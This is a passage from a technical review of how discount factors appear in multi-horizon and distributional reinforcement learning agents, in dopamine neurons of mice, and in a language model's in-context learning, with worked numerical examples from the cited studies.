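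The hyperbolic combination may also have discounted delayed rewards more steeply than true hyperbolic discounting would. A sum of heads with positive weights can't fall more slowly with delay than the head with the largest discount factor. The published settings for Multi-Rainbow are ten heads, a k of 0.01 and a largest discount factor of 0.99. If Hyper-Rainbow used the same settings, cutting off the integral at 0.99 would multiply the intended weight of a reward t steps away by 0.99ᵗ. A reward 100 steps away would then keep about 18 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, compared with 50 per cent under true hyperbolic discounting and 37 per cent under the 0.99 head alone. In Pathworld, lowering the largest discount factor from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error from 0.002 to 0.233.

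In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) also object that Hyper-Rainbow uses the same weights throughout an episode, so its preferences can reverse, like those of the naive agent with the gym membership. To stick to its original plan, it would have to shift weight towards its patient heads as time passed. After 10 steps, the integral implies that the 0.5 head should keep about a thousandth of its original weight and the 0.99 head about 90 per cent. They derived a policy that shifts weight in this way and report better results on Atari than with fixed preferences. Such an agent would act more patiently as an episode went on, even though every head kept the same discount factor.

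### Differences between timescales

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, split one long-horizon value into parts. In their method, TD(Δ), the first part is the value at the smallest discount factor, and each later part is the difference between the values at two neighbouring discount factors:

W₀ = V₀ and Wₖ = Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁

Adding the parts up to Wₖ gives Vₖ. For the reward of 10 in 20 steps, an agent with discount factors of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 would have parts of 1.22, 2.37 and 4.59, which add up to 8.18.

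Subtracting one Bellman equation from the next cancels the reward and gives each part an equation of its own:

Wₖ(s) = average of [ (γₖ − γₖ₋₁)Vₖ₋₁(s′) + γₖWₖ(s′) ]

The shorter-horizon value replaces the reward, so the agent can learn every part by TD learning and learn the short-horizon parts faster.

In the Atari tests, each horizon was twice the previous one, up to 100 steps. TD(Δ) did best in games with frequent rewards. In Hero it scored 29,074, against 21,038 for ordinary PPO. In Zaxxon, where rewards were rarer, it scored 396, against 7,366 for PPO. Romoff and colleagues brought the Zaxxon scores close to the baseline by lengthening the shortest horizon. They also plotted the parts of the value estimate during single episodes and saw the long-horizon part decline well before the agent lost a life, while the short-horizon parts followed more immediate events.

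These parts could confuse someone looking for a value signal in a network. The difference between the values at discount factors 0.99 and 0.9 is largest when a reward is about 25 steps away, and it shrinks to zero as the agent reaches the reward. Ten steps from the reward, dividing the current difference by the next one gives 1.06, an impossible discount factor. The earlier regression fails here even on steps without reward, because the shorter-horizon value acts as a reward on every step. If researchers could also decode that value, they could add it to the regression, and the coefficient of the next difference would be 0.99.

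Romoff and colleagues prove that TD(Δ) and ordinary TD learning give the same total after every update if values are weighted sums of fixed features and the two methods' learning settings match. Decoding only the total would therefore not reveal the parts.

### Predicting each reward separately

A network can also learn the reward schedule directly, without inverting a Laplace transform. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) changed the output of a Q-network so that, for each action, it predicts the discounted reward at each of the next N steps and the total discounted reward after that. These predictions add up to the usual Q-value.

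Their example is a drone with a γ of 0.95 that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which look similar. The separate predictions are very different:

| Route | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

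The drone would choose the coins at any positive γ below 1, so an observer can learn almost nothing about its discount factor from that choice. An observer who knows that the coins are worth the same can get the discount factor from the predictions, since each is 0.95 times the one before.

The observer can find γ without knowing the rewards by comparing predictions from successive states. A reward 10 steps away now will be 9 steps away after the next step, so the current prediction for delay 10 should equal γ times the average prediction for delay 9 at the next state. The same is true of every other delay before the final group. A reward received on the current step affects only the first prediction. The observer would still need the previous section's corrections for random transitions and prediction errors.

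Towers and colleagues trained the network by matching its first prediction to the actual reward and each later prediction to a discounted prediction from the next state. Training the network only on the total did not produce correct separate predictions. When they retrained existing Atari agents to predict rewards 40 steps ahead, the agents' scores approached the originals'. In one Space Invaders scene, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. The first two predictions were sharp, at 6 and 15 steps, but the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. Predictions for different delays also depended on different parts of the screen. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the ball mattered most for a reward on the next step, and the bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps away.

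The main limitation is the number of outputs, since covering 1,000 separate steps would take 1,000 predictions for every action. Designers can reduce this number by grouping neighbouring steps, but the predictions then contain less detail about timing.

### Distributions of returns

All the values so far are averages, so they can't distinguish a certain reward of 10 from an even chance of 0 or 20. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that agents should learn the distribution of the return itself. If the random return is Z, it satisfies an equation much like the Bellman equation:

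Z(s, a) = R + γZ(s′, a′)

Here R is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action, all of which may be random. The two sides are equal in distribution, meaning every possible return has the same probability on both. The mean of Z is the ordinary Q-value (*Intrinsic Benefits of Categorical Distributional Loss*, 2021).

In the categorical version, designers fix a list of possible returns and the network predicts a probability for each. The best-known such agent, C51, uses 51 returns. Multiplying these returns by γ and adding the reward moves them off the fixed list, so the algorithm divides each one's probability between the two nearest entries. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) examines this step and proves that sample-based categorical algorithms converge.

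The quantile version fixes the probabilities instead and learns the returns. With five equally likely outputs, for example, the network learns returns near the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles. It can therefore represent returns of any size without a fixed list of possible returns.

These distributions offer another way to calculate γ. Suppose a step brings a fixed reward c and can lead to only one next state. Then Z(s) = c + γZ(s′). Adding c moves every possible return by the same amount, so it has no effect on the spread. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, therefore satisfies

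SD[Z(s)] = γ × SD[Z(s′)]

Across such a step, the standard deviation is multiplied by exactly γ. The reward can be any fixed amount, including zero, and researchers don't need to know it, because adding a constant doesn't change the spread. If they decode v = aZ + b, the unknown offset b doesn't change it either, and the unknown scale a cancels when they divide one standard deviation by the other.

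This could distinguish agents whose single values are the same. In the corridor described earlier, an agent with a γ of 0.5 and rewards for progress could have the same values as one with a γ of 0.9 and no such rewards. Suppose the corridor ends in a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. One step earlier, the two agents have the following returns.

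| Agent | Possible returns | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, no reward for progress | 0 or 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| γ = 0.5, reward of 0.4 for progress | 0.4 or 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The means are equal, but the standard deviations give the correct discount factors.

A distribution can also separate discounting from the risk of the episode ending. If a reward of 1 is certain on the next step, an agent with a γ of 0.97 has a return of exactly 0.97. With a γ of 0.99 and a 2 per cent risk of the episode ending first, the return is 0.99 with 98 per cent probability and 0 otherwise. Both averages are about 0.970, so an ordinary value estimate would look the same in both cases.

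The calculation works only when later rewards are uncertain, because a guaranteed return has no spread to compare. It also fails when the step itself is random. For example, if a state is equally likely to lead to a guaranteed return of 1 or 0.6, the current state's return has some spread, but neither next state's does.

Categorical agents add a further error, because splitting probability between neighbouring entries preserves the mean but widens the distribution. With 51 entries spaced evenly from −10 to 10, one update can add up to 0.04 to the variance. If the next state's standard deviation is 1 and γ is 0.99, the standard deviation computed for the current state could be 1.01.

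*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that distributional updates settle for a fixed policy but can be unstable while the agent is still improving its policy. Suppose one action always gives a return of 4 and another gives an even chance of 0 or 8. Both have a mean of 4, so small estimation errors can make the agent switch repeatedly between them. Each switch moves the standard deviation between 0 and 4 but leaves the mean unchanged.

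Most distributional agents still choose the action with the highest mean, so learning the distribution doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. Designers can choose a different rule. Moghimi and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of six targets whose rewards differ in size, delay and risk. They combine three attitudes to risk with two forms of discounting, and each of the six combinations makes a different target the best choice.

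One of their agents discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and is moderately averse to risk. It heads for a target that takes 10 moves to reach and gives a reward of 70 or 20 with equal probability. An observer who assumed that the agent maximised average reward with a constant discount factor would need a γ above 0.959 to explain this choice. That would give the target's reward at least 69 per cent of its full weight, but the agent actually gives it 10 per cent. The agent passes up nearer targets because they might give no reward, and the observer would mistake this risk aversion for patience. Distributions in the agent's activations could distinguish the two, because the way the spread shrinks depends only on discounting.

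### Which value chooses the action

Some recent agents learn how to weight their heads. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1. A small gating network assigns each head a weight based on the current state, and the agent acts on the weighted sum. They trained the gate with undiscounted TD errors so that it would give more weight to the heads that best predicted total reward.

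The agent had to learn three grid tasks in turn. In the first, it collected 40 scattered rewards, and agents with a single discount factor did best with horizons of 16 to 32 steps. In the second, it crossed a field of lava to a goal, and horizons of 32 to 512 steps worked well. The third had eight small rewards and a large one that disappeared after a time limit, and the best horizon was 128 steps.

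The gate's weights broadly matched these horizons in the first two tasks. In the third, the weights favoured good discount factors in four runs and poor ones in five others, but the agent learned to collect the large reward in every run, including some where an agent with only the favoured discount factor could not. The head with the most weight is therefore a poor guide to what this agent could do.

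Samiei and colleagues argue that the gate should find the best horizon, but they assume that the head for that horizon has the smallest undiscounted TD error. A head with a short horizon can have a tiny error because it predicts values near zero. For a reward of 10 that is 20 steps away, an accurate head has an error of about 0.08 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 0.00001 with a discount factor of 0.5.

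Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026), in *Q(γ_H)*, set the weights with a formula. Their agent measures how clearly its heads favour one action and gives more weight to long horizons when the preference is clear. On a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the weighted average of the discount factors ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 across states. Albelaihi and Altahhan warn that this average only summarises the weights and is not the discount factor of an equivalent ordinary agent.

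Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two value heads with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99. The average discount factor is 0.945, but the single discount factor that would give a delayed reward the same value as this mixture depends on the length of the delay.

| Delay of the reward | Share of its worth that the mixture keeps | Equivalent discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
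| 1 step | 94.5 per cent | 0.945 | 18 |
| 20 steps | 47.0 per cent | 0.963 | 27 |
| 100 steps | 18.3 per cent | 0.983 | 59 |

A head's weight can also understate its influence. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, the 0.9 head has a value of 10 and the 0.99 head has a value of 100. With equal weights, the 0.99 head would then contribute most of the total.

The agents in this section settle the choice of action in different ways.

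| Agent | What chooses the action | Does one discount factor describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kurth-Nelson and Redish's micro-agents | An equal vote | No, it depends on the delay |
| Hyper-Rainbow | A sum of heads with fixed weights | No, it depends on the delay |
| Multi-Rainbow | The head with the largest discount factor | Yes, 0.99 in the published settings |
| TD(Δ) with PPO | An actor trained on the sum of the parts | Yes for the critic, but not necessarily for the actor |
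| Samiei and colleagues' agent | A sum with learned weights | No, it depends on the delay and the state |
| Albelaihi and Altahhan's agent | A sum with weights based on confidence | No, it depends on the delay and the state |
| Towers and colleagues' agent | The sum of the predicted rewards | Yes, the one set in training |
| Standard distributional agents | The mean of the distribution | Yes, the one set in training |

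If researchers found several values in an unfamiliar network, they could test which ones affect the agent's choices by raising one head's value for a single action. In Multi-Rainbow, this could change the choice only if they raised the acting head's value, although the other heads helped shape the shared network during training. In an agent that acts on a weighted sum of its heads' values, they could calculate a head's weight from how far they had to raise its value to change the choice. Given the weights wₖ and discount factors γₖ, they could calculate the worth of a reward at any delay t as w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + …, and use that curve instead of a single discount factor to predict choices. If the weights changed between states, they would need a separate curve for each state.

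## Discount factors measured in dopamine neurons

Mice have no training code that specifies a discount factor, but neuroscientists have estimated discount factors for individual dopamine neurons from their firing. They do this without training a probe on discounted returns, so they don't risk recovering a discount factor that they chose themselves.

### Why researchers compare dopamine firing with TD errors

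Dopamine neurons in the midbrain release dopamine in many other brain regions, including the striatum, which helps animals learn which actions lead to reward. When an animal gets an unexpected reward, many of these neurons fire in a short burst. Once the animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they fire after the cue and respond little to the reward. If the reward does not come, their firing dips when it was due.

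TD errors follow the same pattern. An unexpected reward of 1 gives an error of 1. When the animal fully expects the reward, the error is 1 − 1 = 0 if it arrives and 0 − 1 = −1 if it doesn't. The cue is unexpected, so it produces a positive error equal to the discounted value of the reward it predicts.

The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a more demanding test, in which monkeys went through a sequence of steps with several possible rewards. The discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle of the sequence, and the dopamine responses closely matched the TD errors implied by that sum. Another review, *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, notes that researchers who know the reward and measure the response can infer the reward prediction in the neuron's input.

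*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell et al., 2025) mentions recent arguments over whether TD learning is a good description of dopamine's role in learning at the level of behaviour. The discount factors below all depend on interpreting dopamine activity as a TD error.

### Fitting a curve to each cell

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, measured how the responses of single dopamine neurons in mice fell as the delay before a predicted reward grew. Each trial began with a green flash on the screens around the mouse. After 1.25 seconds, the mouse smelled one of four odours, each paired with a different delay before water arrived (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). The mice began licking later when the odour predicted a longer delay, so they had evidently learned the delays.

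The dopamine neurons had been made sensitive to light, and the researchers identified them by checking which cells fired promptly after a light pulse. For each cell, they took the average firing rate between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds after each odour and fitted the curve

response = b + αγ^τ

where τ is the delay in seconds, b is a baseline and α is the cell's gain, which sets the size of its response.

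The formula follows from the TD error. No water arrives with the odour, so the error is the discounted value of what comes next minus the value just before the odour. The mouse can't predict which odour is coming, so that earlier value is the same in every trial and becomes part of b. The gain α accounts for the value of the water and the conversion from value to firing rate. Only γ affects how quickly the response falls with delay.

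For example, two cells with discount factors of 0.72 and 0.34 per second would respond as follows, with the baseline removed.

| Predicted delay | Response as a share of α, γ = 0.72 | Response as a share of α, γ = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | 82 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 1.5 seconds | 61 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 3.75 seconds | 29 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 9.375 seconds | 5 per cent | less than 0.01 per cent |

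Masset and colleagues recorded 78 dopamine neurons in eight mice and analysed the 50 that met their criteria, which included a high enough firing rate and a curve that predicted held-out trials. The fitted discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At 0.56, a reward loses half its value in 1.2 seconds. Discount factors one standard deviation below and above the average give half-lives of about 0.7 and 2.7 seconds.

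When the researchers split the trials in half and fitted each half separately, the two sets of discount factors had an average correlation of 0.93. The differences between cells were therefore not mostly noise, but the fitted curve could still be the wrong one. It has three adjustable parameters and only four delays to fit, so it would fit many smoothly falling responses well.

The researchers also fitted a hyperbolic curve, b + α/(1 + kτ), which has the same number of adjustable parameters. The exponential curve fit better across the population by a small but highly significant margin, averaging about 1.5 percentage points of explained variance in the 2023 preprint. An earlier study of monkeys had found hyperbolic discounting in single cells. Masset and colleagues suggest that the earlier study was biased because it used responses to unpredicted rewards as the measurement for zero delay.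 Those responses are typically large and may partly reflect surprise at any striking event.

If single cells discount exponentially, the hyperbolic discounting often seen in animals' choices could come from combining many such cells, much as Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulated animal combined its micro-agents.

### The same cells on a virtual track

A discount factor fitted in one task might reflect the task more than the neuron, so Masset and colleagues analysed a second task. Mice watched a virtual corridor move past at constant speed and received water 7.35 seconds after it started moving. The mice could run, but running did not affect the scene.

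The second task had no sudden cue, so the researchers looked at how firing changed as the reward approached. Of 90 dopamine neurons from 13 mice, 53 fired significantly more as the reward got closer, 32 fired significantly less, and five showed no significant trend. In some cells, firing first slowed down and then sped up.

Differences in discount factor could explain this variety. In continuous time, the TD error before the reward is

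δ(t) = dV/dt + V(t) ln γ

The first term is the rate at which value is rising, and the second is negative because ln γ is below zero. If value rises by 50 per cent over the next second, the error over that second is 0.8 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.2 times the current value for a cell with a γ of 0.8, and −0.25 times the current value for a cell with a γ of 0.5. If the percentage rise per second increases as the reward approaches, a cell with an intermediate discount factor can have a negative error at first and a positive one later.

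The researchers fitted one value curve for all the cells, together with a gain, baseline and discount factor for each cell. The discount factors averaged 0.42 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.23. This method would not work if value rose by a constant percentage each second. Every cell's firing would then follow the same curve apart from its size and direction, and the fit could not distinguish a higher gain from a more extreme discount factor.

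Sharing one value curve is a substantial assumption. If each cell had fully learned its own value curve with its own discount factor, its TD error would stay at zero along the whole track and its firing would not change. Masset and colleagues also tried a model in which each cell has its own value curve but all cells share an estimate of when the reward will come, which becomes more certain as the mouse gets closer. The two models' discount factors had a correlation of 0.93 and put the cells in nearly the same order.

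They recorded 43 of the cells in both tasks on the same day. The rank correlation between a cell's two discount factors was 0.45, or 0.34 on average when they compared randomly chosen pairs of fits, each based on half the trials. They conclude that a cell's discount factor, or at least its rank, is a property of the cell. The evidence for this is moderate, because a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation in rank unexplained. Noise in the delay task can't explain much of the remaining variation, because the two halves of its trials agreed closely. The remaining variation might come from noise in the track task, or a cell's discount factor might really change between tasks.

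### Decoding when the reward will come

A population of cells with different discount factors contains information about when rewards arrive, for the same reason that a bank of value heads does. Masset and colleagues tested this by combining the cells' responses to each odour. They built a table of how much each cell should discount a reward at every tenth of a second up to 12 seconds, then used an approximate inverse of the table to turn the responses into a distribution over reward times. They limited the effect of small errors by suppressing the patterns that the cells could barely distinguish.

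The decoded times closely matched the real delays. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the discount factors among the cells. Using each cell's own discount factor was also more accurate than using the average for all cells, except at the shortest delay. The method recovered only the timing, because the researchers had scaled each cell's largest response to 1 and converted the result to probabilities.

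Masset and colleagues estimated the discount factors from half of the trials and decoded reward times from the responses in the other half, but both halves used the same four odours. If a cell's responses to the odours are stable and the curve fits them, the decoding should work whatever causes the responses to fall with delay. More convincingly, they also decoded reward times from the odour responses using discount factors estimated on the virtual track, and this still did better than shuffled data for the three longer delays.

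### Cells and behaviour

Masset and colleagues also compared the cells' discount factors with the mice's behaviour. They estimated a behavioural discount factor by fitting an exponential curve to the decline in licking, during the 0.6 seconds after the odour, as the predicted delay increased. In the two mice with enough recorded cells, the correlations between the behavioural discount factor and the cells' discount factors were −0.29 and −0.03, neither significant. Licking on the virtual track did not correlate with the cells' discount factors either.

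The cells could still influence patience. Each mouse has many dopamine neurons with different discount factors, and its behaviour could depend on all of them together without matching any one of them. The study does not establish how the brain combines these into a behavioural discount factor. A better test would compare the average or weighted discount factor of a population of neurons with behaviour across many mice. Licking is also a limited measure of patience, since the mice never had to choose between a small early reward and a large late one.

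### A map of reward times and sizes

In 2020, researchers inspired by distributional reinforcement learning proposed that dopamine neurons help the brain represent a whole distribution of possible rewards, not just the average. In this theory, cells differ in how strongly they weight positive and negative prediction errors. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 2 or 8. A cell that weights both kinds of error equally would help learn a value of 5. If it weighted positive errors three times as strongly, the learned value V would settle at 6.5, where 3 × (8 − V) = V − 2. With the opposite bias, it would settle at 3.5. Together, these different values contain information about the spread of possible rewards.

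*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa et al., 2025) combined this idea with differences in discounting. The team identified 43 dopamine neurons in six mice. Sousa's doctoral thesis, *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the task. Some odours predicted a fixed amount of liquid after different delays. Another predicted an amount that varied from trial to trial, always three seconds after the odour began.

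The researchers estimated each cell's discount factor from its responses to the delay odours, and its bias towards positive or negative errors from its responses to rewards of different sizes. They could then decode a joint distribution over the time and size of the reward from only 450 milliseconds of the cells' activity in response to an odour.

The researchers also separated trials in which the mice began licking early from those in which they began late, and found that the decoded reward time correlated with when the mice began licking. This is compatible with the lack of correlation that Masset and colleagues found, since a population could contain timing information that affects behaviour even if no single cell's discount factor predicts that behaviour. However, something else, such as how alert the mouse was, could have affected both the dopamine neurons and the licking.

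Five of the cells had estimated discount factors above 1, with 99 per cent confidence intervals that excluded 1. A discount factor above 1 would mean that a reward becomes more valuable the longer it is delayed. Three of the five cells had been recorded without the zero-delay condition. For these, Sousa and colleagues substituted each cell's response to a reward that arrived after six seconds, which they expected to be smaller than the missing response. The new estimates did not differ significantly from 1. This suggests that the missing delay contributed to the anomaly, but it can't explain the two cells recorded with all the delays. An estimate near 1 also still means that the cell barely discounted. Sousa and colleagues kept all five cells in their analyses.

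The experiment also tested whether discount factors adapt to the delays the animal experiences. The researchers removed the longest delay partway through a session, expecting discount factors to fall, and they did (95 per cent confidence interval for the change: −0.34 to −0.007). They expected removing the shortest delay to raise discount factors, but the interval was −0.07 to 0.22, so there may have been no change. If discount factors do adapt, the weaker of Masset and colleagues' two conclusions might still hold, that cells keep roughly the same order from highest to lowest discount factor. The anomalous cells show that an estimate can depend on which delays are included, so a fair test of adaptation would fit only the delays present both before and after the change.

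### Other explanations for differences between cells

A cell's bias towards positive or negative errors could be mistaken for discounting. In the delay task, just before the odour, the mouse expects roughly the average value of the four odours. The two shorter delays are therefore better than expected and the two longer ones worse.

Suppose a cell has a true discount factor of 0.56 but responds only a third as strongly to negative errors as to positive ones. Its firing would then fall less than it should at the long delays. The exponential curve would fit its four responses almost perfectly but give a discount factor of about 0.38. The correlation between tasks does not fully rule out such a bias, because the bias might persist from one task to another. Researchers could check for it by measuring both properties in the same cell, as Sousa and colleagues did, and fitting them together.

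Dopamine neurons might also differ in which kinds of reward they respond to. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the brain learns separate values for rewards such as food and water, then weights them by current need. The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons encode prediction errors for some types of reward more than others. This could explain some of the variety among dopamine neurons, but probably not the differences in discounting that Masset and colleagues found. They used only water as a reward, and a neuron that responded weakly to water would respond less at every delay rather than discount more steeply.

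Where a cell sends its signals may matter too. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found that information about reward and behaviour was distributed differently across populations of dopamine neurons. A pooled sample could therefore mix groups of cells that have different functions and whose discount factors the brain might never combine.

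### Differences between regions

Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured brief increases in dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum. These increases reflected prediction errors with the longest time horizon in the ventral striatum, a shorter one in the dorsomedial striatum and the shortest in the dorsolateral striatum. In the same order, dopamine's spontaneous fluctuations became faster, past rewards affected it for less time, and its responses reflected steeper discounting of future rewards.

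These measures depend on different assumptions, so their agreement makes the gradient more convincing. But they may not measure the same thing. An animal could average rewards over the past hour to estimate how good its surroundings are and still care mainly about rewards in the next few seconds.

Monkeys may have a similar gradient among the dopamine neurons themselves. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons* (Enomoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) describes one cell in the lower, inner part of the midbrain whose responses best fitted a γ of 0.66, and another in the upper, outer part whose responses best fitted a γ of 0. The cells responded to a cue that started each trial of a task in which the monkey searched for a rewarded option and then chose it again. A step in the model therefore appears to be a whole trial, so 0.66 can't be compared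 directly with the 0.56 per second that Masset and colleagues found in mice. Masset and colleagues found no significant relationship between discount factors and the electrodes' distance from the midline, but they sampled few positions further out.

### Measuring γ by stimulating the circuit

Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount factor in a different way. They directly activated a group of cells in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and recorded how the dopamine system responded. These cells form a circuit with dopamine neurons. Dopamine strengthens the striatal cells' responses to cues that came before it, so their activity can act as a value signal.

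If the circuit computes a TD error, a brief pulse of value should first raise dopamine activity and then lower it. The rise corresponds to γV(s′), when the pulse counts as the value of the new state, and the dip to −V(s) a moment later, when it counts as the value of the state just left. If the two effects have areas P and N, the discount factor is

γ = P/N

Long trains of pulses can test this. While stimulation continues, value is constant, so the TD error should be γV − V, or −(1 − γ)V. Campbell and colleagues found that the dopamine response settled at a negative level, which was more negative at higher stimulation frequencies. If the circuit measured only how fast value was changing, which is equivalent to γ = 1, the response would have returned to zero.

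For example, if the rise has an area of 9 and the dip an area of 10, γ is 0.9. This γ applies over the interval between the two effects. If that interval were half a second, a γ of 0.9 would correspond to a discount factor of 0.81 per second.

Because the experimenters create the value signal themselves, they don't need to know what the animal finds rewarding, how far away the reward seems or whether the animal has finished learning. The method assumes that the circuit responds in proportion to its input and that the dip comes only from the subtracted value. A separate inhibitory process that lasted longer than the pulse would increase N and make γ look too low. The method also measures how one circuit processes value, which may differ from how the whole animal chooses between rewards.

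### Applying the methods to artificial networks

Researchers could easily use controlled delays with an artificial agent. For example, they could place it at the entrance to corridors of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps that all end in the same reward, and show the length only at the entrance. They could then fit b + αγ^τ to each unit's activation, with τ in steps. This curve suits a value signal as well as a TD error, and they wouldn't have to choose a discount factor to create labels. They could also use many more than four delays, which would make it easier to tell an exponential curve from other shapes.

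Testing the same unit in two tasks would also be useful. A unit that represented only corridor length might fit the curve in one task, but it would be unlikely to give the same discount factor in another task where length and delay were unrelated. As with decoded values, researchers should also vary the reward size, which should change a value signal but not a representation of distance. These controls matter more in a large network than in a brain recording, because some of the network's thousands of units will fit almost any curve by chance. Masset and colleagues, by contrast, began with cells that they already had reason to believe carried TD errors.

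An artificial network may have no units equivalent to dopamine neurons. In most agents, the training program computes the TD error outside the network and uses it to change the weights. The trained agent does not need to compute the error to act. Researchers would usually have to look for value estimates instead, and an actor network may not represent value either.

Stimulation should be simpler in an artificial network than in a mouse because researchers can set any activation exactly. If they found a network that computed TD errors as it ran, they could hold its value signal constant, as in the long pulse trains, and divide the resulting error by the value to get γ − 1.

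A mouse learns what the odours mean with whatever discount factors its brain already uses. But to teach an artificial agent four new cues, researchers would normally have to resume its training and again choose a discount factor for the training algorithm. A curve fitted afterwards might reflect that choice. They should therefore use delays the agent learned in its original training, such as corridors or countdowns, and leave its weights unchanged.

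## Prediction-error signals in a language model learning from its prompt

A language model's weights stay fixed while it learns a game from its prompt, and no training program computes TD errors for it. If it uses TD errors, it has to compute them in its activations, where researchers can look for them.

Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. The prompt contains a record of past actions and their rewards. The model picks the next action, the researchers add that action and its reward to the record, and the model chooses again. Any improvement in its choices must come from the record, because nothing else has changed.

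In October 2024, Demircan and colleagues posted a preprint on their search for TD errors in Llama 3 70B. The published 2025 version has the same main results and several extra checks. Llama had been trained only to predict the next token of text, not to estimate values.

### A game with two choices

In the first of three tasks, Llama makes two choices per episode. It first picks left or right, which leads to a state called "apple" or "orange" and earns no points. It then picks left or right again, receives some points, and the episode ends. The same choices always have the same results. The researchers ran the game 100 times, with 30 episodes per run, and made the choices in the first seven episodes at random to give Llama experience to learn from. Llama scored well above chance and often found the best route. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters stayed at about chance.

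Demircan and colleagues then compared Llama's choices with those of simple learning programs. They measured the fit by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a program gives a higher probability to the choices Llama made. A Q-learner, which updates its Q-values with TD errors, scored 2,729 with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and 2,864 with γ set to 0. The gap of 135 averages 1.35 per run, so in a typical run Llama's choices were about four times as likely under the Q-learner with γ at 0.99. A paired test across runs gave p = 0.001.

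A program that repeats past choices scored 5,745, but it was a weak comparison because it did worse than random guessing. Guessing would score at most 4,159 over the experiment's 6,000 choices, and any program with an adjustable preference for repetition could match that by setting the preference to zero. The published version adds a better comparison suggested by a reviewer. This "look-up" program finds the best-scoring episode so far in which it visited the current state, and favours the action it took there. The Q-learner fitted Llama's choices better than this program too.

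The researchers trained a separate SAE on each of Llama's 80 layers. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learner's TD error, the highest they found, which means the two share about a third of their variance. The feature jumped when Llama reached an unexpected state or received an unexpected reward. The correlation is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers picked the best match among many features. They also averaged the reference TD error over the last four steps, partly because that gave a good fit.

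Setting this one feature to zero before each choice made Llama earn fewer points and behave less like a Q-learner. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same block did not make Llama's choices less like a Q-learner's. Multiplying the TD feature by −10 (called "clamping" in the preprint) weakened the correlations with Q-values and TD errors in later blocks.

This is reasonable evidence that Llama uses the feature, but a feature with almost no correlation may also do very little in this game, so a fairer control would remove equally active features. A more specific test would be to raise the feature just after an action. If the feature acts as a TD error, Llama should become more likely to repeat that action in that state, whereas damage to some more general ability would only make its choices worse.

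### Predicting another agent's moves

In the second task, Llama read the history of a Q-learner finding its way across a five-by-five grid and predicted its next move. The Q-learner lost a point for every move except the one that reached the goal, which earned a point. The researchers used 50 Q-learners, all with a γ of 0.99.

Llama's predictions improved as it read more. They were better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was not just memorising sequences of moves. Removing the rewards from the prompt also made its later predictions worse, but swapping their plus and minus signs did less harm. This is odd if Llama was learning values from the rewards, because the swap makes the goal look like the worst place on the grid. Perhaps Llama partly used the rewards as markers, since the goal still stands out when the signs are reversed.

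The SAE features matched TD errors more closely here. The researchers chose four features from four blocks, each correlated with TD errors at 0.75 or above, and set them to zero. Llama's predictions became much worse, while removing the least correlated features from the same blocks made little difference.

The look-up program predicted the moves about as well as Llama on this grid, because the agents always started in the same place and came to follow a fixed route. The researchers therefore added a seven-by-seven grid with random starting positions. Llama still learned to predict the moves there, but the look-up program performed near chance. On both grids, Llama's features also correlated more strongly with Q-values than with look-up values.

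### Learning a map without rewards

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a list of 401 words produced by a random walk on a hidden network of 15 nodes, each with its own word, and predicted the next word. The nodes formed three communities of five, with a few links between communities.

TD learning can still be useful here because it can learn to predict visits instead of rewards. The successor representation is a table with an entry M(s, s′) for every pair of states. Each entry is the average number of future visits to s′ when starting from s, with later visits discounted:

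M(s, s′) = average of [ 1(s₀ = s′) + γ1(s₁ = s′) + γ²1(s₂ = s′) + … ]

Here 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In a corridor the agent walks down once, the entry for a cell two steps ahead is γ². An agent with this table can calculate the value of any state by multiplying each entry by the reward for being in the corresponding state and adding the results. If the rewards change, it can recalculate the values without relearning the table. The TD error for each entry has the usual form, with a visit in place of the reward.

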